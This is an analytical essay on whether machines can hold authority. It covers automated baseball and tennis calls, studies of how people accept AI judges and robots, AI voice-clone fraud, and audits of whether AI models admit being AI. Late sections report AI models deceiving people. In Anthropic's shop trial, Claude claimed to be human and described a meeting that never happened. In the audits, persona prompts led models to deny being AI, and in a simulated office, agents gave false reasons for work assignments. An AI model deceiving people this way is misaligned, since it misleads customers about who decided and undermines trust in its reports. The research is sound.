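Major League Baseball adopted a more cautious arrangement for its 2026 season. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the plate still calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call by tapping his cap or helmet. The tracking system then shows where the ball went, and its result replaces the umpire's call if they differ. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire's call was right.

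In a trial during spring training in 2025, teams made about four challenges a game, and each took about 14 seconds. The system overturned 52 per cent of the challenged calls, or about two a game, out of roughly 150 pitches at which nobody swings. Players picked the calls they thought were mistakes, so the 52 per cent figure isn't the umpires' overall error rate.

The league had to redefine the strike zone before a machine could make final calls. The traditional zone runs from the hollow below the batter's knee to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stands ready to swing. Umpires judged this by eye. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, running from 27 per cent to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height, however he stands. For a batter six feet tall, that is from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches off the ground. People at the league decided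 what should count as a strike, and the machine only measures whether a pitch meets that definition.

Since 2024, an automated system in South Korea's professional baseball league has judged every pitch and sent the result to the plate umpire through an earpiece for him to announce. In April that year, the system called a strike, but the umpire missed the call and announced nothing. The pitcher's team noticed the discrepancy on its tablet only after several more pitches, and the umpires ruled its protest too late. A broadcast microphone then picked up the crew agreeing to say they had heard the system call a ball. The league dismissed one of the umpires and suspended two others.

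Bergstra worried about a machine that could have authority only by passing for a human official. Here, by contrast, the Korean umpires tried to pass off a human mistake as the machine's ruling, because the machine's ruling was the one people would accept. The episode also shows that the official call can differ from the machine's output. The system had registered a strike, but the pitch was scored as a ball because, under the Korean procedure, the call took effect through the umpire.

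### Whether a line call is a decision

Tennis is the strongest counterexample to Bergstra among these cases. Professional players obey a machine on almost every court they play on, and everyone knows it is a machine. This disproves the covert reading of his claim, on which a machine gets no authority from a role if everyone knows it is a machine.

The dealer's program signed contracts in the sales manager's name, but this system makes no calls in anyone's name, and these courts employ no line judge for it to stand in for. These differences weaken the other reading, on which the system openly impersonates a line judge. It does work that humans used to do, but if that were enough for impersonation, a cash machine would impersonate a bank clerk, and it would be hard to see what could ever count against the claim.

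A better defence is that a line call is a measurement rather than a decision. The system measures a fact, where the ball landed, as a thermometer measures temperature. Machines with binding output are also much older than artificial intelligence. Drivers must stop at a red light, but nobody thinks the traffic light holds an office.

This defence would apply equally to line judges, who used the same narrow rule, had no discretion, and were still plainly officials of the match. If applying a narrow rule isn't decision taking, line judges never took decisions, and neither does a clerk who works out a fixed dog tax. Calling the line also isn't what Bergstra terms action determination, because the system issues a result for other people to act on, and that result remains in the score.

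The system has authority but no intentions. It has no view about who should win the point and expects nothing to follow from its call. By Bergstra's definition, a machine's line call is therefore not a full decision, and perhaps only one of a low degree. This supports his conclusion, but for a different reason from the one he gave. He named roles as a separate obstacle, and that obstacle no longer exists in tennis. His premise about roles therefore fails, even if the system takes no decisions.

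The comparison with a traffic light is harder to dismiss, because the tennis system's output might likewise be binding without the system holding any role. But the system judges a particular event and settles a disagreement between two people, while a light changes on a timer or when a car arrives. The system also took over a position that the rules of tennis already recognised, along with the power to settle line calls. Still, its role is limited, because it has a power but no duties, and it can't explain its calls or feel ashamed of its mistakes. One could equally describe the calls as the tournament's own, delivered by a device. The council faced the same choice with its salt program, but in tennis the choice makes little difference because the point goes to the same player either way.

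### Titles, binding outputs and roles

The cases differ most in who has to act on what the machine produces.

| Machine | Who conferred the position | What it issues | Who signs or announces it | Who must act on it | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | The prime minister, under a presidential decree | Answers and sealed documents, but no known tender awards | Nobody, in the case of tenders | Nobody, in the case of tenders | The prime minister |
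| SKAI | The government, as sole shareholder | Reports, and one vote of doubtful validity | Unclear for written ballots | The fund's managers, if the vote is valid | Unclear |
| AI arbitrator | Both parties, by agreement | A draft award | A human arbitrator | Both parties, once she has signed | The human arbitrator |
| Tennis line calling | The rules of the sport | Final line calls | A recorded voice | The players and the chair umpire | The tournament |
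| Baseball challenges | The rules of the league | Final answers on challenged pitches | The system, on a display | The umpire and both teams | The league |

Diella and the AI arbitrator both have titles without powers. This is less embarrassing in the arbitrator's case because it does useful work and nobody promised that it would rule alone.

Baseball's system makes binding corrections, but it would not usually be called an umpire. A human still holds that position and makes the calls, and the system can correct one only when a player requests a correction.

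Tennis is the one case where a machine plausibly holds a role with authority, and that role covers a single factual question. The case is enough to refute the claim that a machine holding such a role is unimaginable, but it is weak evidence about judges or ministers, who mostly decide questions that nobody has reduced to measurement in advance. Germany draws the line in nearly the same place, at decisions that involve discretion.

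SKAI is the hardest to classify. It was elected, has a date of appointment and is listed in the attendance table, so it has the form of a role-holder more fully than the tennis system does. Its post also involves real discretion over billions of dollars. But it lacks a clear legal right to hold that post. Kazakhstan's parliament could grant one by amending a single sentence of the company law, without any change to SKAI's software.

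## How people respond to decisions they know come from AI

Tennis players accept a machine's line calls, but they have little choice, since a player who refuses to play on loses the match. Researchers have tried to measure whether people accept a machine's authority more widely. Some ask people how fair a decision seems or whether they would comply with it, while others observe what people do. Fairness ratings are the weakest of these measures, because someone can think a parking fine is unfair and pay it anyway.

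### AI judges

For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans in September 2020 to read a story about a man who loses his case and rate the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Depending on the version, the man fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether he could work out how much each factor had counted. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

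On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was a modest 0.58 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if we picked one participant who read about the human judge and one who read about the algorithm at random, the first would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The type of case made a bigger difference. Participants gave about 4.4 to the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence, but about 3.6 to the human arbitrator who refused the refund.

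Holding a hearing and giving an understandable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, for humans and algorithms alike. An algorithm that did both seemed about as fair as a human who did neither. This helps algorithms only where human judges are too busy to hold hearings or explain their decisions, since a human judge who did both would still seem fairer.

The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it could not understand John. If so, most participants did not share Susienka's reason for wanting a human judge, and a good published record might change their minds. But this part of the analysis is weaker than the rest because Chen and colleagues could not randomly assign beliefs about accuracy, as they did the judges. People may have rated the algorithm as inaccurate because they already disliked it.

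A later project by some of the same researchers tested a court in which a human makes the final decision after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with purely human and purely algorithmic decisions in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again measuring how fair participants said the decisions were. According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's seminar announcement about an earlier version, the human judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly.

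Adding a human reviewer, even for a minimal review, closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants and partly among Black liberals. Participants apparently cared that a human was involved, but not much about what the human did. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which an institution makes a flawed automated process look legitimate by adding a human who does very little.

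These findings don't show that people would disobey an AI judge. In 2022 Chen and colleagues cited older research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, but their own participants didn't have to obey anything. A half-point difference on a fairness scale may not affect whether people show up for a court date if they would be arrested for missing it.

### Automated decisions outside court

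What people want from a decision-maker may be harder to capture in a rating. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held five workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. They expected AI to do mechanical tasks well but to apply its criteria rigidly. Many regretted the lack of what the researchers call negotiability, the chance to get a decision-maker to look beyond the formal criteria.

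These are stated attitudes from small groups, and they are old. Language models can respond to unusual facts, so the complaint now applies more to what an institution lets its system do.

Giving reasons is another possible remedy. Erasmus University Rotterdam lists a 2026 paper by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach on how providing reasons makes public decisions seem fairer and helps bridge the gap between humans and AI. This is an easy way to win acceptance, perhaps too easy, because the stated reasons need not be the ones that produced the decision.

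### Obedience to robots

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, measured what people in Poland did when a robot gave the orders. They adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist told participants to give another person electric shocks, though nobody really received any. The Polish version stopped at the tenth button, supposedly 150 volts, according to Science in Poland, a news service. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and twenty from a robot. Obedience was very high in both groups, and the researchers found no effect of who gave the orders.

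With twenty people in each group, however, only a very large difference could have been distinguished from chance. If 18 people had obeyed the professor and 14 the robot, the gap would still have been too small.

The same researchers, with Magda Franjo, used a duller task in a 2025 study. Participants changed the extensions of computer files, supervised by a human or by a humanoid robot called Pepper, which urged them on if they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent the human. The difference in effort was larger, with people changing an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. The university's summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give the twelve-point difference in obedience.

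Most people obeyed something they could see was a robot. This counts against the covert reading of Bergstra's claim, on which an openly artificial agent gets no authority. The participants were probably partly obeying the university, which had put the robot in the room and was running the experiment. A defender of the covert reading could use this to explain their obedience, but it applies equally to the human supervisor, whose authority over the files also came from the university.

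*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several other studies of robots, whose results conflict. People complied more with a robot security guard when it seemed more human-like, and less with punishments when a robot administered them. One experiment found more compliance with a robot that had authority, and another found more with a robot that had none. The most relevant experiment put each participant in a team with a human and a robot. Participants followed whichever of the two had authority, which suggests that the assigned role mattered more than whether a human or a robot held it.

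### Pushing back at work

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce much of what makes people obey an institution. Participants meet the machine once, usually for an hour or less, and can leave without losing a job or a licence. They have no colleagues who already follow its instructions and no manager who checks whether they comply. In a real institution, these pressures could make people accept a machine they would resist in an experiment, though long experience of its mistakes could make them less willing to accept it.

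Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, looked at workplaces where such pressures exist. They interviewed 16 American workers, each for about an hour and a half, and found AI in three roles:

- **Assistant:** in healthcare, AI suggested diagnoses or flagged problems, and doctors decided.
- **Arbiter:** in finance, AI approved or refused loans, and bank staff explained the result to customers.
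- **Manager:** in jobs such as crew work at a chain, recruiting and supply planning, AI assigned work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow.

The doctors had the least need to push back, because checking and overruling the system was part of their job. But bank staff had few ways to add information or change the system's decisions, even though customers expected them to explain refusals. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, where they believed from experience that the system had missed something. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for workers having to answer for outcomes they no longer decide.

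Workers under an AI manager could push back, but doing so had consequences. A recruiting director said that if you rejected the recommendation, you had to "explain yourself to the team", whereas you didn't have to defend following it. A crew member at the chain said that someone came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. They followed it for a while, "but eventually, we just go back to what we want". A supply chain analyst complained that when people ignored the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

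So these systems' authority depended heavily on human enforcement. The crew obeyed while someone was checking and gradually stopped afterwards, much as they might have with an unpopular human manager. The bank's system had firmer authority, because staff had to pass on even the refusals they thought were wrong.

The study relies on workers' own accounts of their behaviour, and 16 people are too few to show how common any of this is. Each role also came almost entirely from one industry, so the differences could be due to whether people worked in banking or medicine rather than to the kind of AI. Lee and colleagues had published findings from another part of the same sessions in 2024, so the workers were describing systems older than today's AI agents.

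### What the label does

People who cooperate less with an AI than with a human may be reacting to how it behaves or only to knowing that it is an AI. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated these explanations in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* by lying to roughly half of their participants about whether their partner was a human or an AI.

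They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Altogether 698 people, recruited online, played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The numbers in each group were:

| Actual partner | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
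|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

Cells in the same row differ only in how the partner is labeled, so a difference in cooperation between them shows the effect of the label. Cells in the same column differ only in whether the partner is a human or a bot, so a difference between them shows how well each gets people to cooperate.

People cooperated slightly more often with bots (46 per cent of the time) than with humans (41 per cent), mainly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosing that the bots were bots reduced cooperation with them by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage. The label had no clear effect in the first round, but in the next two rounds people were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human who had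 made the same earlier moves.

Another 190 people learned that their partner was a bot and also read that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. They behaved much like those who had not read the advice.

The separation is not perfect, because the bot's program adjusted to its partner's moves. When people defected more against a disclosed bot, the program lowered its target payoff and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Some of the ten points may therefore come from the program's response to the extra defections.

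The label still mattered in some newer experiments. *When Trust Collides* (2025) compared how people played the same kind of game with AI agents described as humans, as language models or as rule-based programs. Cooperation was about six percentage points higher with the agents described as humans. There was no detectable difference between the two AI labels, so language models' reputation for being clever does not seem to have increased cooperation.

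Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that such results may occur because people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. If officials' authority depends partly on people's sense of obligation, a machine in the same post could have less authority even when everyone considers it competent.

People may cooperate with an AI as readily as with a person if they can talk to it first. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Those playing the AI cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not chat with it, 84 per cent when they could chat before each game, and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with a human partner before every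 round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and faded in the later games.

This experiment is the best recent evidence against a fixed penalty for machines, but it does not prove that the AI label no longer matters. Everyone who played the AI knew it was an AI, and it was an unusually good partner. It nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which could have outweighed any remaining prejudice. No pair of humans played without chatting, so the experiment also can't show whether people penalised the silent AI and conversation removed that penalty.

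Some people prefer AI from the start. Anwar and Georgalos cite Qin and colleagues' 2025 analysis of 163 studies, which found that people favour an AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Both conditions hold for tennis line calls, but arguably neither does for sentencing. The preference was weaker in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes, so surveys may overstate how much people would welcome an AI official.

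A partner in a game has no authority, however, and cooperating with a partner is different from obeying an authority. A more direct test would use real decisions, such as parking fines. A city could have an officer and a program assess each fine separately, and include only the cases in which they agree. Half of the drivers, chosen at random, would get a notice giving the officer's finding, and the other half would get one giving the program's. Both notices would be true, and the city could count how many drivers in each group paid, appealed or ignored them. This would show how attributing a decision to a program affects compliance with a real authority, though drivers might pay only to avoid the penalty for not paying.

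### The incentive to conceal

Where people comply less when told that a decision came from AI, whoever runs the system gains by not telling them. Suppose a company's program asks 10,000 customers a year to pay a disputed charge of $50. If 60 per cent pay when they think a person decided and 50 per cent pay when they know a program did, concealment brings in an extra 1,000 payments, or $50,000. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to make concealment unprofitable. The ten-point difference comes from the 2019 game and may be quite wrong for bills, but even a one-point difference would be worth $5,000 a year.

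*Human-Machine Interactions*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about that experiment, gives the example of help desks, where bots might solve problems faster if they could pass as human. Callers would benefit too, so an organization could have good intentions in hiding a bot. Officials at a court or tax office might likewise convince themselves that secrecy helps people accept good decisions.

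The 2026 court experiments suggest that an institution could get much of this benefit without lying, by having a judge spend a minute on a case and then telling people that a judge reviewed it. This takes less time than a proper review and is safer than impersonation, since there is a real judge. Public bodies may find it more tempting than impersonation because they usually have an official available to sign.

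The incentive to conceal AI isn't universal, and it can reverse. The Korean baseball umpires attributed their own mistake to the machine because its calls had more authority than theirs. If Anwar and Georgalos's result holds outside the laboratory, a company might gain more by letting customers talk to an openly artificial agent than by disguising a silent one. Hearings and understandable decisions also improve how people see an AI judge without deceiving anyone. But they take more work than leaving out a disclosure, and an institution could use them and still conceal the AI.

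People cannot consent case by case to a bot passing as human, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out, because asking for permission would reveal that it is a bot. They raise the possibility of a general policy that people accept in advance, and compare it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weaker for official decisions. A jury can judge a violinist's playing without seeing the violinist, but someone refused a benefit may need to know that a program made the decision before they can ask for a human review.

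## AI that passes for a human decision-maker

Suppose that a criminal clones the voice of the city's purchasing officer, phones the city's salt supplier, and tells it to deliver the next load to a different depot. The supplier's manager recognises the voice, remembers that the officer is in charge of purchasing, assumes that someone in that post can redirect a delivery, and sends the trucks. The manager has obeyed the officer's authority, although the officer never used it.

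The manager relied on four beliefs. She could have checked each of them, but people seldom do.

| What the manager believes | How she could check | What people usually go by |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is the purchasing officer | Call the officer back on a number already on file | A voice, a face or a name on a screen |
| The officer holds the post | Look in the city's directory | Memory, or the title the caller gives |
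| The post includes the power to redirect deliveries | Read the contract or the purchasing rules | The officer's seniority |
| The officer is using that power now | Look for a written order in the purchasing system | The caller's confidence and urgency |

When a criminal poses as a real purchasing officer, the manager who gets the request is still right that the officer runs purchasing and can redirect deliveries. Looking the officer up in the directory will therefore reassure the manager. An invented official is easier to expose, because the directory won't list him. AI is dangerous here because it can imitate the voice and face people use to recognise someone they know.

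### How well people can tell

The best-known evidence that AI can pass for a person in text is an experiment Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it only 36 per cent of the time, so the instructions mattered at least as much as the model.

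Voices are also hard to judge. *RealityTest* (2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, cites a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60 per cent of the time. Listeners also took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. The second figure matters more for impersonating officials, because the manager in the salt example has to judge whose voice it is as well as whether it is human.

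A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people told real videos from fake ones with an average accuracy of about 57 per cent, which could not be distinguished from guessing. Most of the experiments used recorded clips made with older software. People might do better on a live call, where they can ask questions, but today's fakes are also better. Participants in all these experiments also knew to look for fakes, whereas an employee on a routine call usually isn't looking for them.

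### Criminals who pose as real officials

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police said criminals had impersonated everyone else on the call, using video and audio of the real people from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The South China Morning Post reported that police had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme in the city before.

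The employee was suspicious at first, but Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside and realised what had happened only after checking with the head office in Britain. The presence of colleagues on the call was not evidence that it was real, because the same criminals controlled them too. The call must still have seemed like a good test, since real colleagues would probably notice an impostor. Checking with head office exposed the fraud because the criminals did not control the answer he got there.

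The following year, someone used AI to pose as the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* describes an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looked like an official email address, but Signal lets users choose any display name. In mid-June 2025, the impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people.

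The impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. An American official told the Associated Press at the time that the attempts had failed. A Secretary of State has no power to give a foreign minister orders, so the impostor was relying on Rubio's rank to get replies.

In a larger fraud case, American prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three people over the theft of about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. Police arrested the three in Europe, and they are awaiting extradition, according to ABC News'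 *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

In the alleged scheme, an employee in the accounts department first got an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The employee then got a call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to another impostor, posing as a lawyer at a major firm, for instructions on where to wire the money. An outside lawyer normally has no authority to order a company's staff to pay anyone, but these instructions seemed to have force because the chief executive had apparently delegated the matter. Confidentiality also gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues about it.

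A Mexican case followed a similar sequence. In October 2026, a judge ordered proceedings against a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán and four others, including members of his family. Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) reports that they are accused of using AI to pose by phone as Supreme Court justices, governors and officials of the presidency. Update Me's *Detienen a familia que usaba IA para suplantar funcionarios y extorsionar* (2026) reports that a supposed private secretary made first contact and said a superior would call. The "superior" then claimed to have instructions from above and asked for money, for example to speed up a payment or secure a government job.

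The former treasurer's knowledge of how government works may have been as useful as the cloned voices, because he could choose a plausible official for each victim. The group had allegedly operated since at least 2021, when convincing voice clones were much harder to make. The request should have made victims suspicious even if the voice was real, since no justice or governor has the power to sell a public job. The callers claimed political influence, which people may believe an official has even if no rule grants it.

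Other criminals threaten to use powers that the official they impersonate does have. In October 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported that scammers had copied a particular sheriff's voice. They used it to threaten Florida residents with arrest (News Facts Network, *Scammers Use AI Clone of Florida Sheriff to Threaten Residents With Arrest*, 2026). Sheriffs can arrest people, so a resident who looked up the sheriff's powers would find nothing wrong. Scammers also impersonate election candidates, who may hold no office at all. That same month, the FBI warned about scammers who cloned candidates' voices to get money and voter data (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026).

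In most of these cases, a human criminal seems to have used AI as a disguise. One defendant in the $129 million case allegedly played British lawyers himself, reading from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". These frauds therefore differ from the impersonation by artificial agents that Bergstra wrote about. But they show that people will obey something that only looks and sounds like a role-holder, and people would presumably still do so if a program also chose the words.

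### How much money people lose

Complaints to the FBI about people impersonating government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to MeriTalk (2026). Nearly all of the increase in losses came from the larger number of complaints, since the average loss per complaint rose only from about $23,000 to about $25,000. GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) attributes the success of such scams to the authority and urgency that people associate with institutions.

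These figures cover every method, including ordinary text messages and phone calls by people using their own voices. They also leave out much of the fraud against companies. The FBI separately counted $3 billion in 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal often poses as an executive or supplier.

The FBI also reported losses from AI-related scams for the first time (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It received 22,364 complaints about them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses from internet crime. But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the count covers complaints that refer to AI, so it would miss a victim who never realised that a voice was fake and might include one who wrongly blamed AI. Many of the complaints also don't involve officials. The loss from AI impersonation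 of officials is therefore unknown, and adding the $798 million to the $893 million would count some cases twice.

### Businesses whose AI passes for staff

Unlike a criminal, a business that lets customers mistake its AI for an employee may have the right to make the decision. Suppose a bank's program introduces itself as Marcus from the loans team and refuses an application. The refusal is the bank's own and takes effect, and the customer is wrong only in thinking that a human called Marcus considered her case.

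*RealityTest* reports a survey of 503 people in Britain, 63 per cent of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the respondents' examples came from customer service. Some of the suspected bots may have been people reading from scripts, so the survey doesn't show how often businesses were hiding their use of AI.

A customer who is unsure can ask. To find out what answer she would get, the researchers collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries and put the direct ones, such as "Are you a bot?", to 17 text models and six speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instructions about whether to disclose that it was an AI. The researchers counted only clear admissions as disclosure. The rates they report for individual text models include:

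| Model | Replies that disclosed AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

The text model with the lowest rate disclosed that it was an AI in 8 per cent of replies, and the speech models ranged from 10 to 57 per cent. Google's models were among the lowest in both groups. A low rate doesn't mean the model usually claimed to be human, because evasive replies also counted as non-disclosure. Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the ranking may be out of date. The differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that disclosure depends on how a company trains each model and does not simply rise with capability.

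The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. The business's instructions could matter even more. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI", even the models that had done best disclosed that they were AI only 3 to 27 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90 per cent with no role or instructions to below 5 per cent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had earlier found the same weakness in models told to keep up a human persona for a simulated romance scam. None of the 300 replies that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 gave to questions such as "Are you a bot?" disclosed that the model was an AI.

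Relying on customers to ask would also miss most of them. Participants asked directly in only 31 per cent of the responses in the *RealityTest* collection. If 100 unsure customers behaved like these participants, and the model disclosed 66 per cent of the time, about 20 would get a clear answer. If the model were instructed to conceal that it was an AI, only one or two would. Some of the others might find out another way, such as by asking for a video call. But the researchers had told participants to find out whether they were talking to an AI, so the share of real customers who ask is probably lower.

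Models are also less likely to disclose that they are AI when they are instructed to act as human professionals. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave such instructions to 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked each one four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge. Without a professional persona, the models revealed that they were AI in over 99 per cent of their answers. The rate was 60 per cent for a financial adviser, 34 per cent for a small business owner, 27 per cent for a classical musician and 24 per cent for a neurosurgeon. Individual models averaged between 3 and 74 per cent across these roles, and bigger models did not reliably disclose more.

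On the first question alone, the "neurosurgeon" disclosed that it was an AI less than 4 per cent of the time. In one conversation, the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. A patient who believed this would be trusting qualifications that did not exist. Diep's instructions gave the neurosurgeon a much grander biography than the financial adviser, with 25 years of experience at top medical centres, so the gap in disclosure between the two may not come from their professions.

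Diep never asked the models directly whether they were AI, so his rates are not comparable with those in *RealityTest*. Telling the neurosurgeon models to prioritise honesty raised disclosure only from 23 to 26 per cent, but telling them to answer honestly if someone asked about their "true nature" raised it to 67 per cent. A business can therefore make its AI much more open about being an AI with one sentence of instruction, and another business can prevent disclosure just as easily. Because businesses have a financial incentive to conceal, leaving the choice to them is risky.

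### A model that claimed to be human unasked

Sometimes a model claims to be a person although nobody has asked it to pose as one. The best-known example comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the AI testing company Andon Labs. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its instructions described it as a digital agent.

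On 31 March, according to Anthropic's account, the model referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

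Anthropic employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. The model then sent several emails to the company's security staff. Its notes described a meeting with them that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone, as an April Fool's joke, had altered it to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not say why the episode started or how it ended.

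The model gained no authority from the claim, because its customers knew they were dealing with Claude. It already had a real but modest role as the shop's manager, and it could set prices without being human. A stranger who reached the same system by phone would have been less able to spot the mistake. One incident with a model that Anthropic has long since replaced is very weak evidence about how often this happens.

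*RealityTest* has a category for replies in which a model claims to be human, such as "No, I'm Marcus — just a regular guy", although the roles it gave models did not tell them to do so. A business that specifies only a job for its AI could therefore end up with one that lies to customers about being human.

More recent models also say false things on someone's behalf without being told to deceive, though not necessarily about being human. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated a company in which AI agents ran employees' Slack accounts and divided up work for them. Two employees had privately said they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them. Among the agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to protect this preference, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons for the assignment they wanted. The researchers did not test whether the agents would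 claim to be the employees themselves.

### Who gets hurt, and how

The best-documented harm is that people obey false instructions. Arup lost its money this way, and the FBI's figures include thousands of complaints about impostors, even if AI played no part in many of them. The person who obeys may also be blamed, although an employee who follows an apparent order from the chief financial officer is doing roughly what the company trained him to do.

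A person can also lose the chance to contest a decision. A customer who thinks a human named Marcus refused her loan has no reason to use any right she has to human intervention. An impostor could do this more directly by phoning someone waiting for a benefits decision and telling her that her appeal has failed. If she believed the call, she might miss a real deadline. This harm is a prediction based on how appeals work. The fraud cases involved money or account access, and the disclosure audits measured what models wrote, not what customers did afterwards.

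People may also stop believing real officials. The State Department sensibly warned its partners about fake accounts after the Rubio messages, but anyone who takes such warnings seriously will also doubt some genuine messages. A Florida resident who has heard about the cloned sheriff might hang up on a real deputy. The closest experimental evidence comes from Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who found that politicians could win back some support by calling true written reports of a scandal fake, but not when there was video. It is plausible that people will ignore genuine orders because of AI impersonation, but this is still a prediction.

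Some extra doubt would be worthwhile. Suppose a company's finance staff receive 1,000 payment requests from executives a year and spend ten minutes confirming each one. At $60 an hour, that costs about $10,000 a year, which pays for itself if it prevents one loss the size of Arup's every 2,500 years. A ten-minute delay could be much more harmful for a resident confirming that an evacuation order really came from the sheriff.

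## AI-written decisions issued under a human's name

In concealed AI authorship, a real role-holder issues, as his own, a decision that AI produced. Suppose a city's purchasing officer pastes the bids for road salt into a chatbot, asks which one should win, and sends out the answer as his award. A losing supplier who phones to check will learn that the officer did send the notice and had the authority to send it. The supplier's only mistake is to believe that the officer compared the bids.

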